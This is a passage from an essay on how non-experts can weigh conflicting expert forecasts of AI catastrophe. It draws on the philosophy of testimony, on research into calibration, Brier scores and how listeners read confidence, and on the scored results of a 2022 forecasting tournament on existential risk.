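Non-experts can still easily check some things about an argument, such as whether someone has made one at all. For example, any reader could open Amodei's essay and check Zvi's complaint that it makes a claim about safety without arguing for it. But this kind of check separates careful speakers from careless ones, so it helps little in the hardest disputes, which are between careful people. In the 2023 study, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so Goldman's test would not have favoured either group.

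### Which expertise counts

Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a trainee has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as useful as the field's methods are for the question at hand. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can build and test models, but no university can test students' knowledge of how a superintelligence behaves, because none exists to study.

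He also distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about the main questions of a field and can use them to answer new ones. In the weak sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers think of it. Two people with opposite views on the main questions can both be experts in the weak sense, but at most one can be an expert in the strong sense. On the question of extinction, credentials can establish expertise only in the weak sense, because nobody can yet check whose beliefs are true.

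The question also spreads over several fields, and each covers a part.

| Part of the question | Field that studies it | What its experts can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| What will AI systems be able to do, and can their makers control what the systems aim at? | Machine learning | How firms, voters and governments will respond |
| Could an AI system break into other computers and hold them against defenders? | Computer security | Whether anyone will build a system that tries |
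| How fast will firms adopt AI, and what will happen to output and wages? | Economics | How capable the AI will be |
| How quickly did earlier technologies change societies? | History | Whether AI resembles them |
| How should someone turn mixed evidence into a probability? | Forecasting | Which technical arguments are sound |

Credentials are most useful when a reader checks them against each claim separately. Hubinger's job makes him well placed to say that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His estimate of the chance of extinction also depends on how fast AI improves, what rival companies do and whether governments step in. His job gives him less of an advantage in judging those. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, but their main claim is about how slowly technologies spread, which is a subject economists and historians study.

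Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when experts pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. In Levy's example, someone who understands how viruses evolve will usually lack the competence to say whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Trespassers can be hard to identify. William Happer, a physicist, denies that people are causing climate change, and one philosopher has called him a trespasser for it. Levy points out that climate science draws on physics, so being a physicist doesn't settle whether Happer is trespassing. With AI, anyone who gives a single probability of catastrophe has to judge matters from every row of the table. Trespassing is therefore a reason to trust all such numbers less and doesn't favour either side.

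An expert's field doesn't help much in deciding whom to believe, because the Forecasting Research Institute found few differences between the answers of economists, computer scientists and the other groups on its panel. Eminence doesn't help much either. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS.

Part of the dispute falls outside every field's expertise. Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), discussing the pandemic in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, writes that epidemiologists know how to slow a virus but have no exclusive knowledge of how to weigh personal freedom against illness and death. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher can't tell anyone how much risk of catastrophe is worth taking to get cures sooner.

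### What the speakers stand to gain

A novice can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman says that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the novice should trust the other more. Interests can distort sincere opinions too. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap may be innocent, since companies may choose to study their most promising drugs, but it is large enough that a reader should want to know who paid.

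Critics of the AI companies make a similar argument about the companies' leaders. Predictions of abundance attract customers and investors. Predictions of doom may do so too, because they imply that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and because frightened governments may write rules that favor the companies already in the lead. Marx's article for Zeteo, for example, is headlined *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*.

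Suppose the critics are right about the incentive, and a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous. If she believes a chief executive would be 90% likely to warn of danger whether or not AI was dangerous, his warning is no evidence either way, and she should stay at 10%. If she thinks he would be only 60% likely to warn if AI were safe, she should move up to about 14%. She should go below 10% only if she thinks he would be more likely to warn if AI were safe than if it were dangerous. So a motive to speak can make a warning useless as evidence, but it seldom makes the warning evidence of safety.

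If leaders gain from both predictions, their interests also don't explain why they make one rather than the other. Statements that seem to go against the speaker's interests are more informative. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, for example, does little to promote Anthropic. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, a column by a political commentator, reports that a significant number of senior people in the industry say in conversation that they are making decisions the public should be making.

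Hinton quit his job at Google and Coxon quit his at Anthropic, and both then warned the public. Someone who only wanted to promote an employer's products would have little reason to quit and denounce the employer, so these departures are good evidence that at least some of the alarm is sincere. They are weaker evidence about the size of the risk, since the people who resign in protest are the most worried, and colleagues who stay because they see little danger don't make the news. Leaving a company doesn't remove every personal interest either. Guerrero notes that experts also want prestige and influence, and want people to believe them.

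The same suspicion applies to the other side. A critic of technology has readers who expect criticism, and a professor who has published a theory of slow change would prefer not to retract it. Levy observes that climate sceptics, whose own funding is often attacked, accuse climate scientists of following grant money and prestige, and that a novice can't easily tell how much each incentive distorts experts' judgment. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, because they make even agreement within the field misleading. Researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. AI safety research attracts money only while its funders take the danger seriously, and research on making AI more capable depends on investors expecting a profit.

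None of this shows that anyone's claim is false. A roofer who profits from repairs may be right that a roof leaks, and the homeowner's best response is to have someone who won't get the repair job inspect it. Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators work inside AI companies would provide a similar check on current systems, though evaluators can't inspect a superintelligence that nobody has built.

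### Anderson's criteria

In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that ordinary citizens can judge scientific testimony well, even if they can't judge the science, and that a web search gives them much of what they need. Her criteria overlap with Goldman's but are more specific. As Levy summarises them, a citizen should first rank each speaker by expertise. Someone with a doctorate ranks above someone with a master's degree, an active researcher ranks above someone who only has a doctorate, and a researcher who has won major grants and awards ranks higher still.

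The citizen should then look for signs of dishonesty or irresponsibility. Grundmann's summary of these includes past fraud, misrepresenting opponents, citing only favourable evidence and evading peer review, in which other researchers check a paper before publication. Guerrero, who builds on Anderson's list, includes repeating a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation, and claiming expertise outside one's field. Finally, the citizen should find out whether the experts agree.

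Grundmann says that signs of dishonesty are a reason not to follow an expert, but that their absence isn't a reason to believe her, because people who know nothing about a subject can also be honest. The criteria therefore only rule out some speakers, and the non-expert has to rely on agreement among the rest. This works well for climate change, since nearly all the qualified and honest people are on one side.

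The last step relies on an expert consensus, which doesn't exist for AI. Hinton and LeCun are both near the top of the hierarchy, and they disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity. The warning signs also fit this dispute badly, because strict rules about peer review and staying within one's field would disqualify almost everyone the public has heard of. Yudkowsky and Soares made their case in a popular book, Amodei on the web, and Narayanan and Kapoor in an essay.

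The criteria work better for narrower claims. Most of the experts in Field's survey thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and both sides in the 2023 study expected AI to surpass people at most kinds of work this century. Both samples have weaknesses, but a layperson can find some expert agreement on claims like these, which she can't on the probability of catastrophe.

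### Levy's case for giving up

Levy thinks that the search for criteria is a mistake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A novice can't settle the question herself, so she has to judge how reliable the experts are.
2. In a lasting dispute, each side can produce arguments, supporters, credentials and accusations about the other side's motives. Applying any criterion therefore raises a further question, such as whether a reply is any good, whether the supporters think independently or whether the money corrupts.
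3. Answering those further questions takes expertise, either in the field or in how fields relate to one another.
4. Experts who pass judgment outside their own field are usually unreliable, and learning that someone reached a judgment this way is a reason to discount it.
5. A novice knows even less than a trespassing expert, so her judgment deserves at least as much suspicion.

He concludes that people can use the criteria only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people universities endorse, while someone who trusts other institutions can check credentials, funding and supporters just as carefully and reach the opposite view.

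For example, a friend of the Talking Points Memo columnist recommended a report on AI risk by RAND, an American think tank with close ties to the government. The columnist found its proposals sensible, then checked the footnotes, which led overwhelmingly to Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and the institutes around them. The columnist already thought these people's reasoning was sloppy, and so began to distrust the report's analysis too. A reader who admired Bostrom would have found the same footnotes reassuring. Footnotes also can't show why one group dominates them. The group may have shut out dissenters, or few other people may have studied the question.

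Grundmann offers a possible answer to the claim that judging experts takes expertise. A layperson can know in general terms how scientists are selected, through training, open competition and rewards for critical thinking. She can treat anyone selected this way as an expert in a minimal sense, unless she learns that the standards have broken down, as they did when Nazi Germany imposed its race theory. On his account, she should then follow the view that most of these scientists share. This takes some knowledge of institutions but none of the field. Levy would reply that dissenters call the selection "gatekeeping", and that a novice can't show they are wrong. On AI, Grundmann's method gives her no view to follow, because scientists don't share one.

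I would be too quick, though, to throw the criteria away.

 

Levy's argument is about deciding which expert is right, and rejecting a bad piece of evidence takes much less expertise. A reader doesn't need to understand machine learning to see that a newspaper has applied a ten-year probability to a four-year period. Levy grants that reminding people to check credentials or funding sometimes helps. He also argues that if a simple check could settle a dispute, people would already have used it and the dispute would be over. That argument is more convincing for climate change, which people have debated for decades, than for AI, where newspapers were still making elementary mistakes about deadlines in the autumn of 2026.

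But the gap between 20% and 0.12% remains after a reader has made all the simple corrections. Here Levy seems to be right, and a novice who picks one of those numbers by weighing up the experts is probably following people she already trusted.

### When sincerity is in doubt

Guerrero worries about cases where the expert knows far more than the listener, both of them know it, and their interests differ. Examples include salespeople, politicians, doctors explaining a bad outcome and scientists seeking grants. Other philosophers who write about testimony often imagine a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to mislead anyone.

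Experts in this position will sometimes say things they doubt or don't believe. The listener can't tell when, because she lacks the knowledge to catch them. According to a widely held view, a person knows something only if she couldn't easily have been wrong about it. This listener could easily have been wrong, since an insincere expert would have sounded the same. Guerrero concludes that an expert's word alone doesn't give her knowledge in such cases, even when it is true.

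Disclosing interests doesn't solve the problem. Most readers know that Altman runs OpenAI, so they learn nothing when an article mentions it. Credentials help to show whether someone is an expert, but they are little help in judging whether she believes what she says.

The best approach is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the experts' sincerity. Guerrero gives the example of Chinese airline officials who had to be on a flight as 1999 became 2000, when many people feared that computers would fail. Passengers didn't need to trust what the officials said, because the officials had a strong reason to make sure the computers worked. Scoring forecasts gives forecasters a milder incentive to say what they believe, and that incentive is weak when the score arrives decades later.

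Agreement between people with different incentives is also useful evidence because, as Guerrero points out, it is unlikely to come from money or ambition alone. The two sides' agreement about future AI abilities in the 2023 study is valuable for this reason, since the sceptics had no obvious reason to exaggerate those abilities. This test works only where the two sides agree, but a person making a decision can sometimes act on a probability without having knowledge in Guerrero's demanding sense.

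Guerrero also wants a public database of experts' qualifications, past successes and any evidence about their honesty. Courts and journalists could draw names from it at random, so that nobody could choose an expert who suited them. AI Impacts' surveys do part of this for AI researchers, though they don't show how honest or accurate each researcher has been. Guerrero admits that a database would help less if everyone in a field had the same bias.

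### What an afternoon can settle

A reader with one free afternoon to examine Hubinger's estimate can begin with his own post and confirm the event, the deadline and the probability. She has reason to check these herself, since Time warns that journalists often lack the competence to judge what experts tell them. He cites the media scholar Matt Carlson, who argues that quoting a source lets a journalist publish a claim without vouching for it.

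She can then look up Hubinger's job, which tells her what he is likely to know and who pays him. She can also find out whether he has ever misrepresented opponents or ignored a refutation. A survey or two will show her that many experts take the danger seriously and that their estimates differ enormously. If she has time, she can read Narayanan and Kapoor's essay alongside one by someone who expects rapid change, and note whether each deals with the other's main point. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay should address AI that helps to build better AI, and the other should address how long firms take to adopt new tools.

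By evening she would know what the claim is, whether the speaker is qualified to make each part of it, and which objections he or his allies have left unanswered. She still wouldn't know whether current training methods can give a superintelligence safe goals, whether the people who agree with Hubinger reached their views independently, or whether 10% should be 1%. More reading might not help much, since the sceptics in the 2023 study spent weeks on the arguments and barely changed their estimates.

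## Whether confident forecasters are more accurate

Trusting whoever sounds surest often works in ordinary life. A plumber who says at once where the leak is has probably seen many like it. A reader who can't tell whether 10% should be 1% may be tempted to judge forecasts the same way. Whether this works depends on what "sure" means, because listeners tend to confuse four different things.

A forecaster can sound sure without giving an extreme probability (one close to 0 or 100%), or give one without sounding sure. Altman's "the takeoff has started" sounds certain but contains no probability, while Musk's "~100%" is an extreme probability. Hubinger's post about extinction had a cheery exclamation mark, as Tim Harford noted in the Financial Times in September 2026, but its probability was only "more than 10%".

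*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, illustrate the difference with a city where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she can't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Listeners can't judge calibration or discrimination from how a forecaster sounds, only by comparing many forecasts with what happened.

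### The Brier score

The usual way to make that comparison goes back to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For questions with a yes-or-no answer, the *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

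Suppose Ann and Ben each forecast the same ten events, and seven of them happened. Ann said 95% every time. Each event that happened adds (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025, to her total, and each one that didn't adds 0.95², or 0.9025. Her score is the average, (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.2725. Ben said 70% every time, so his score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Both backed the right side seven times, but Ben is the better forecaster because his score is lower. Ann would have done better by saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

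Cara answers the same questions. She gives five of the events a 100% chance, and all five happen. She gives the other five a 40% chance, and two of them happen.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibrated? | Tells likely from unlikely events? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 95% ten times | No | No | 0.2725 |
| Ben | 70% ten times | Yes | No | 0.21 |
| Cara | 100% five times, 40% five times | Yes | Yes | 0.12 |

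Cara has the best score, although she was certain half the time. Extreme probabilities are a fault only when the forecaster doesn't know enough to justify them.

The score also gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. If an event's true chance is c and the forecaster says p, her expected penalty is c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p², which simplifies to c(1 − c) + (p − c)². Her forecast doesn't affect c(1 − c), but (p − c)² grows as p moves away from c, so her best answer is her honest estimate of c. If the true chance of each of Ann's events is 70%, the second term for a 95% forecast is (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625, which is the difference between Ann's score and Ben's.

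Someone who followed Ann and Ben one question at a time, without keeping score, could easily prefer Ann. Each time an event happened, her 95% was closer to the truth than Ben's 70%, so she beat him on seven of the ten questions. She lost overall because the scoring penalized her three misses so heavily.

### What listeners make of confidence

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence also led them to think he had been right more often.

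In Price and Stone's study, the overconfident adviser and the moderate one were each right on 18 of 24 stocks. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun's *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), the two always predicted the same direction, but the overconfident adviser added 15 percentage points to the moderate adviser's probability. Where the moderate adviser said 65%, he said 80%. Price and Stone concluded that people use a *confidence heuristic*, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser is a better one. They acknowledged that the students might instead have found the bolder judgments easier to tell apart. The overconfident adviser's probabilities were also closer to the outcome for most of the stocks.

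People also seem to judge forecasts by a different standard from Brier's. Naborn and Bogard (2024), in *The Pick-the-Winner-Picker Heuristic*, told 164 people about two pundits. One predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 points, and the other that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. People preferred the pundit who picked Smith, a medium-sized effect, even though that pundit was off by 6 points and the other by 4. Accuracy on the margin may be a better guide to whom to trust next time, even if it is reasonable to care more about who wins an election. In a simulated tournament that Naborn and Bogard ran using professional forecasts of American football games, forecasters who had picked a winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next one than those who had come closer on the margin.

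A study in *Management Science* is consistent with this. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that people often prefer predictions with a better chance of being exactly right, even at the risk of larger mistakes. An audience that remembers exactly correct predictions and forgets how large the errors were will favour bold forecasters.

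### What happens when listeners see the errors

Confidence can also make people less credible when they turn out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. When the key witness made no visible error, students believed her more if she was absolutely sure. In the versions given to the other half of the students, she was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left the victim's room, and students found her less credible if she had been sure than if she had been unsure.

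In the other experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. At first they believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, they believed the uncertain one more. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun concluded from two further experiments in 2008 that people treat confidence as a sign that a witness is right until they can see how well her confidence matches the facts, and then judge her by how well it matches.

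The students who preferred the overconfident financial adviser also had feedback, so having feedback isn't enough. Sah and colleagues suspected that the feedback must also be easy to use. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with prizes for accuracy. Each participant got written advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers claimed 95% confidence on average and others 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each guess.

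When participants could see the correct answers, they rated inaccurate advisers lower if the advisers had sounded sure (2.23 on a five-point scale) than if they hadn't (2.84). They rated accurate advisers higher if they had sounded sure (4.00) than if they hadn't (3.67). But confidence had no clear effect on how far participants followed the advice. They moved their guesses 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's number and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate one's.

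Sah and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 377 people and varied how easily participants could learn whether the adviser was right. One group found out for free, and another never found out. A third group could find out by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph, half of what a perfect guess earned.

| Feedback on the adviser | Moved towards a sure adviser | Moved towards an unsure adviser | Did the adviser's accuracy matter? |
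|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% of the way | 63% (the difference could be chance) | Yes: 82% for accurate advisers, 53% for inaccurate ones |
| None | 93% | 60% | No |
| At a price | 77% | 54% | No clear effect |

A small price was enough to make people rely on confidence again. In the group that could pay for feedback, 44% bought it at least once, and they bought it only 22% of the times they had the chance. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. So confidence made the advice more persuasive and made people less likely to discover that it was wrong.

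The participants were mostly students guessing weights for small prizes, so the exact percentages won't apply to other settings. But checking an AI forecaster's record requires far more than a lottery ticket, because a reader has to find old statements, work out what they meant and decide whether they came true. Sah and colleagues similarly say that political candidates and management consultants often make predictions too vague, conditional or distant to check.

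### Uncertain people and uncertain advice

Despite these results, a forecaster may not have to claim more certainty than she has to win an audience. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguish an adviser's own confidence from the certainty of the advice. In their 11 studies, 4,806 participants predicted uncertain events after hearing from an adviser. They rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range, stating a probability or calling one outcome more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

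Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception: people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably". In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) put a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value, around an adviser's number. In all but one, this made people at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own.

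Price and Stone's students did prefer the more extreme numbers, which is hard to reconcile with this. One difference is that both advisers gave probabilities in the same style, so the students were choosing between two numbers rather than between certainty and uncertainty. The students also saw that the higher number was closer to the outcome on most trials.

An AI researcher can therefore say "I put it at 10%, give or take a lot" in a steady voice without losing her listeners. She would probably lose some of them if she said "I'm not really sure, but maybe 10%", even though it conveys nearly the same information. Those listeners would be reacting only to her manner.

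Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong to measure how reflective people were. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless certainty made sense in the situation. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. This is a sensible cue, because a forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones will be surer of some than of others, but it is easy to fake.

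### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades checking whether political experts' confidence was justified. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Moore and colleagues, who include Tetlock, report that the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points. The gap was more than 20 points for long-term forecasts in their own field and about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside it. Experts were no more accurate in their own field than "dilettantes" from other fields.

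Expertise can make overconfidence worse because information can raise confidence without raising accuracy. In a 1965 experiment that Moore and colleagues cite, psychologists who read more of a patient's life history became more confident in their diagnoses without becoming correspondingly more accurate. Experts have more of this kind of information than anyone else, and can always find some that supports their forecasts.

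Tetlock also found that how experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than what they believed. Borrowing labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he distinguished *hedgehogs*, who explain most events with one big idea, from *foxes*, who combine many smaller ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes forecast better, and hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-term questions in their own field. The experts the media consulted most were also more overconfident than their less famous colleagues, so newspaper readers hear from experts who are more confident than the profession as a whole.

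These labels don't help much in choosing a side in the AI dispute, because both sides look like hedgehogs. Yudkowsky and Soares base nearly all their predictions on one argument about superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor base most of theirs on one argument about how slowly technologies spread. The labels also describe averages over many people, and some hedgehogs turn out to be right about their central argument.

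Tetlock's study has weaknesses as evidence against experts. Moore and colleagues point out that his experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in probability, little practice and, perhaps most importantly, no quick and clear feedback. The dilettantes were also experts in other fields, so their success doesn't show that a randomly chosen person would have done as well.

A listener also can't tell from the finding which way to correct an AI forecast. Overconfident forecasts are too close to 0 or 100%, so the finding is as much a reason to doubt Yampolskiy's 99% chance of catastrophe as LeCun's effective zero. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance is 90% sure of survival. If people who say 90% are right only 70% of the time, a mechanical correction would raise her estimate of extinction to 30%. That would be a strange correction for a very rare event, since forecasters may mostly overestimate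 the chances of such events. A listener can't correct her estimate without knowing how accurate forecasters are on events of that kind.

### Forecasters who knew they would be scored

Tetlock and his colleagues later showed that ordinary people can do much better under good conditions. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded a tournament in which 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions over three years. One question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. On average, the forecasters gave a 65.4% chance to the outcome they thought most likely, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time.

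In this tournament, more confident forecasts were generally more accurate, except at the very top of the scale. Events that forecasters gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time, but events they called certain happened only 84% of the time. Forecasters expressed certainty in about one forecast in thirteen, and these forecasts were especially unreliable soon after a question opened, before much evidence had come in. Unlike their confidence, forecasters' view of their own expertise on a question was only weakly related to their accuracy.

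Moore and colleagues randomly assigned the volunteers to different conditions. Those who worked alone without training were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points. An hour of training in probability reduced this to 2.0 points for people working alone, and training combined with online teams reduced it to 0.7. The benefit lasted the whole forecasting year.

These forecasters followed the news closely, and most had at least an undergraduate degree. Their questions differed from the largest ones about AI because most resolved within a year and IARPA avoided events with a chance below 10% or above 90%, which it considered too easy. The tournament therefore shows that people can learn when to give a 60% chance and when to give 80%, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone can tell a 10% risk of extinction from the 0.12% that the median sceptic gave in the 2023 study.

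### When confidence tells a listener something

Sah and colleagues' ratings can be used for a rough calculation of when it pays an adviser to sound sure.

 

When participants saw the correct answer for free, they rated a confident adviser 0.33 points higher than an unsure one if she was right (4.00 against 3.67) and 0.61 points lower if she was wrong (2.23 against 2.84). An adviser who cares only about her rating should therefore sound confident if her chance of being right is above 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.33), or about 65%. The same calculation for the free-feedback group in the second experiment gives a threshold of about 80%. When feedback is free, then, the advisers who sound confident will mostly be those with good reason to, so their confidence is some evidence that they are right.

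Without feedback, participants rated sure advisers at 3.54 and unsure ones at 3.20, and accuracy made no difference to the ratings. An adviser in that situation would do best by always sounding sure. If every adviser did this, a listener would learn nothing from how sure any of them sounded.

Confidence is informative when forecasters get quick feedback and face consequences for errors. Weather forecasters meet both conditions because they and the public learn every day whether it rained. In the IARPA tournament, a public leaderboard ranked people by their Brier scores. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that this feedback mattered, but their data don't show how. The volunteers were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Knowing they would be scored may have improved their calibration more than seeing the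 scores did.

Age doesn't seem to substitute for feedback. In *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, Prims and Moore (2017) found that people become more certain with age that they know the truth, at least when they state their certainty as a probability.

Most long-range forecasts about AI meet neither condition. A prediction for 2050 gives no feedback for decades. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that anyone looking for skilled forecasters start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. Nobody can test forecasts of human extinction this way. If extinction happened, no one would be alive to score the forecasts, so any scores people collect will favour those who gave it the lowest probability.

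Mistaken forecasts also do little damage to a forecaster's reputation. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early American economic forecaster who advertised his successes heavily, though his methods didn't work especially well. Journalists still ask Hinton about extinction despite his mistaken 2016 forecast about radiologists. Often a forecast is too vague for anyone to tell whether it was wrong.

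Researchers can get feedback sooner by asking about smaller events. Harford reports that Tetlock now works on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People will be able to observe some of the smaller ones. But forecasters who are good at predicting those might not be good at judging extinction if a superintelligence would fail in ways that today's systems don't.

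### The case for confidence

Knowledge makes people more confident, so listeners can often use confidence to identify who knows more. Distrusting everyone who sounds sure would also be a mistake. Astronomers, for example, rightly predict eclipses decades ahead without hedging. Researchers writing in The Conversation describe an experiment in which two people had to agree on a suspect. Each had a computer-made picture of the suspect's face that the other couldn't see, and one picture was better than the other. The people with the better pictures were much more confident and tended to persuade their partners, and most pairs agreed on the right suspect.

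Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were true. The surer people were of a particular judgment, the more likely it was to be right. But people who were more self-confident in general were less accurate. When the team repeated the study with 498 people, the first result held up, but the second was less consistent. A listener would therefore do better to pay attention to a speaker's unusual confidence in a particular claim than to the speaker's general self-confidence.

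In both experiments, the correct answer already existed and some participants had better access to it. With superintelligence, it isn't clear that anyone has better information. If Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is sound, they are right to be nearly certain, and softening their forecast to 50% to seem reasonable would mislead people. But they would sound just as sure if the argument had a flaw. Their confidence is a reason to examine the argument, but a listener can't judge from it whether the argument works.

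Hedging, however, can protect a forecaster from ever being proved wrong. Nothing that happens in the next few years could refute Marks's statement that AI could "possibly" cause extinction in that time. A low numerical probability is also hard to refute. Suppose someone gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 10% chance, when the true chance is 1%. If none of the first ten happens, that is only weak evidence against the forecast, because there would be a 35% chance of that result even if the 10% figure were correct. That chance doesn't fall below 5% until 29 disasters in a row have failed to happen.

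Ann's overconfidence showed much sooner. Ten questions were enough, because if her events had really had a 95% chance, seven or fewer of the ten would have happened only about 1% of the time. Musk has taken a similar risk with his "~100%" for 2030, although people may still disagree in 2031 about how to compare an AI's intelligence with that of all humans combined.

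## What the record of AI forecasts shows

Researchers have scored some forecasts about AI against what happened. Most of these forecasts are about tests of what AI systems can do, because a test gives a definite number within a year or two.

The most useful set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They finished revising their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results show what informed people expected just before AI became front-page news.

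### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report that relies on the tournament's figures. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, discussed the questions, and forecast again. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined groups debated and revised their forecasts again. They debated 59 questions, which the institute later counted as 172, apparently because many covered several dates.

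The institute could reward accuracy on a question about 2024, but the answers to questions about 2100 will come too late to award prizes. For long-run questions, it therefore rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the other participants would say, hoping that people who do this well also predict events well. It also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially moved the other. The discussion may not have been very good. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some participants also complained online about careless answers. One remembered people giving an event a higher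 chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A few complaints can't show how common such answers were, but they are a reason not to assume that all 169 participants thought hard for four months.

### What the forecasters got wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four results about AI. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was AI systems' gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

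| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. One of the superforecasters wrote that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. That suspicion was a reasonable starting point, given AI's long history of disappointments, but it turned out to be a poor guide to the next three years.

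Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so a reader who trusted the experts because they were more accurate on AI would have been further off on climate technology.

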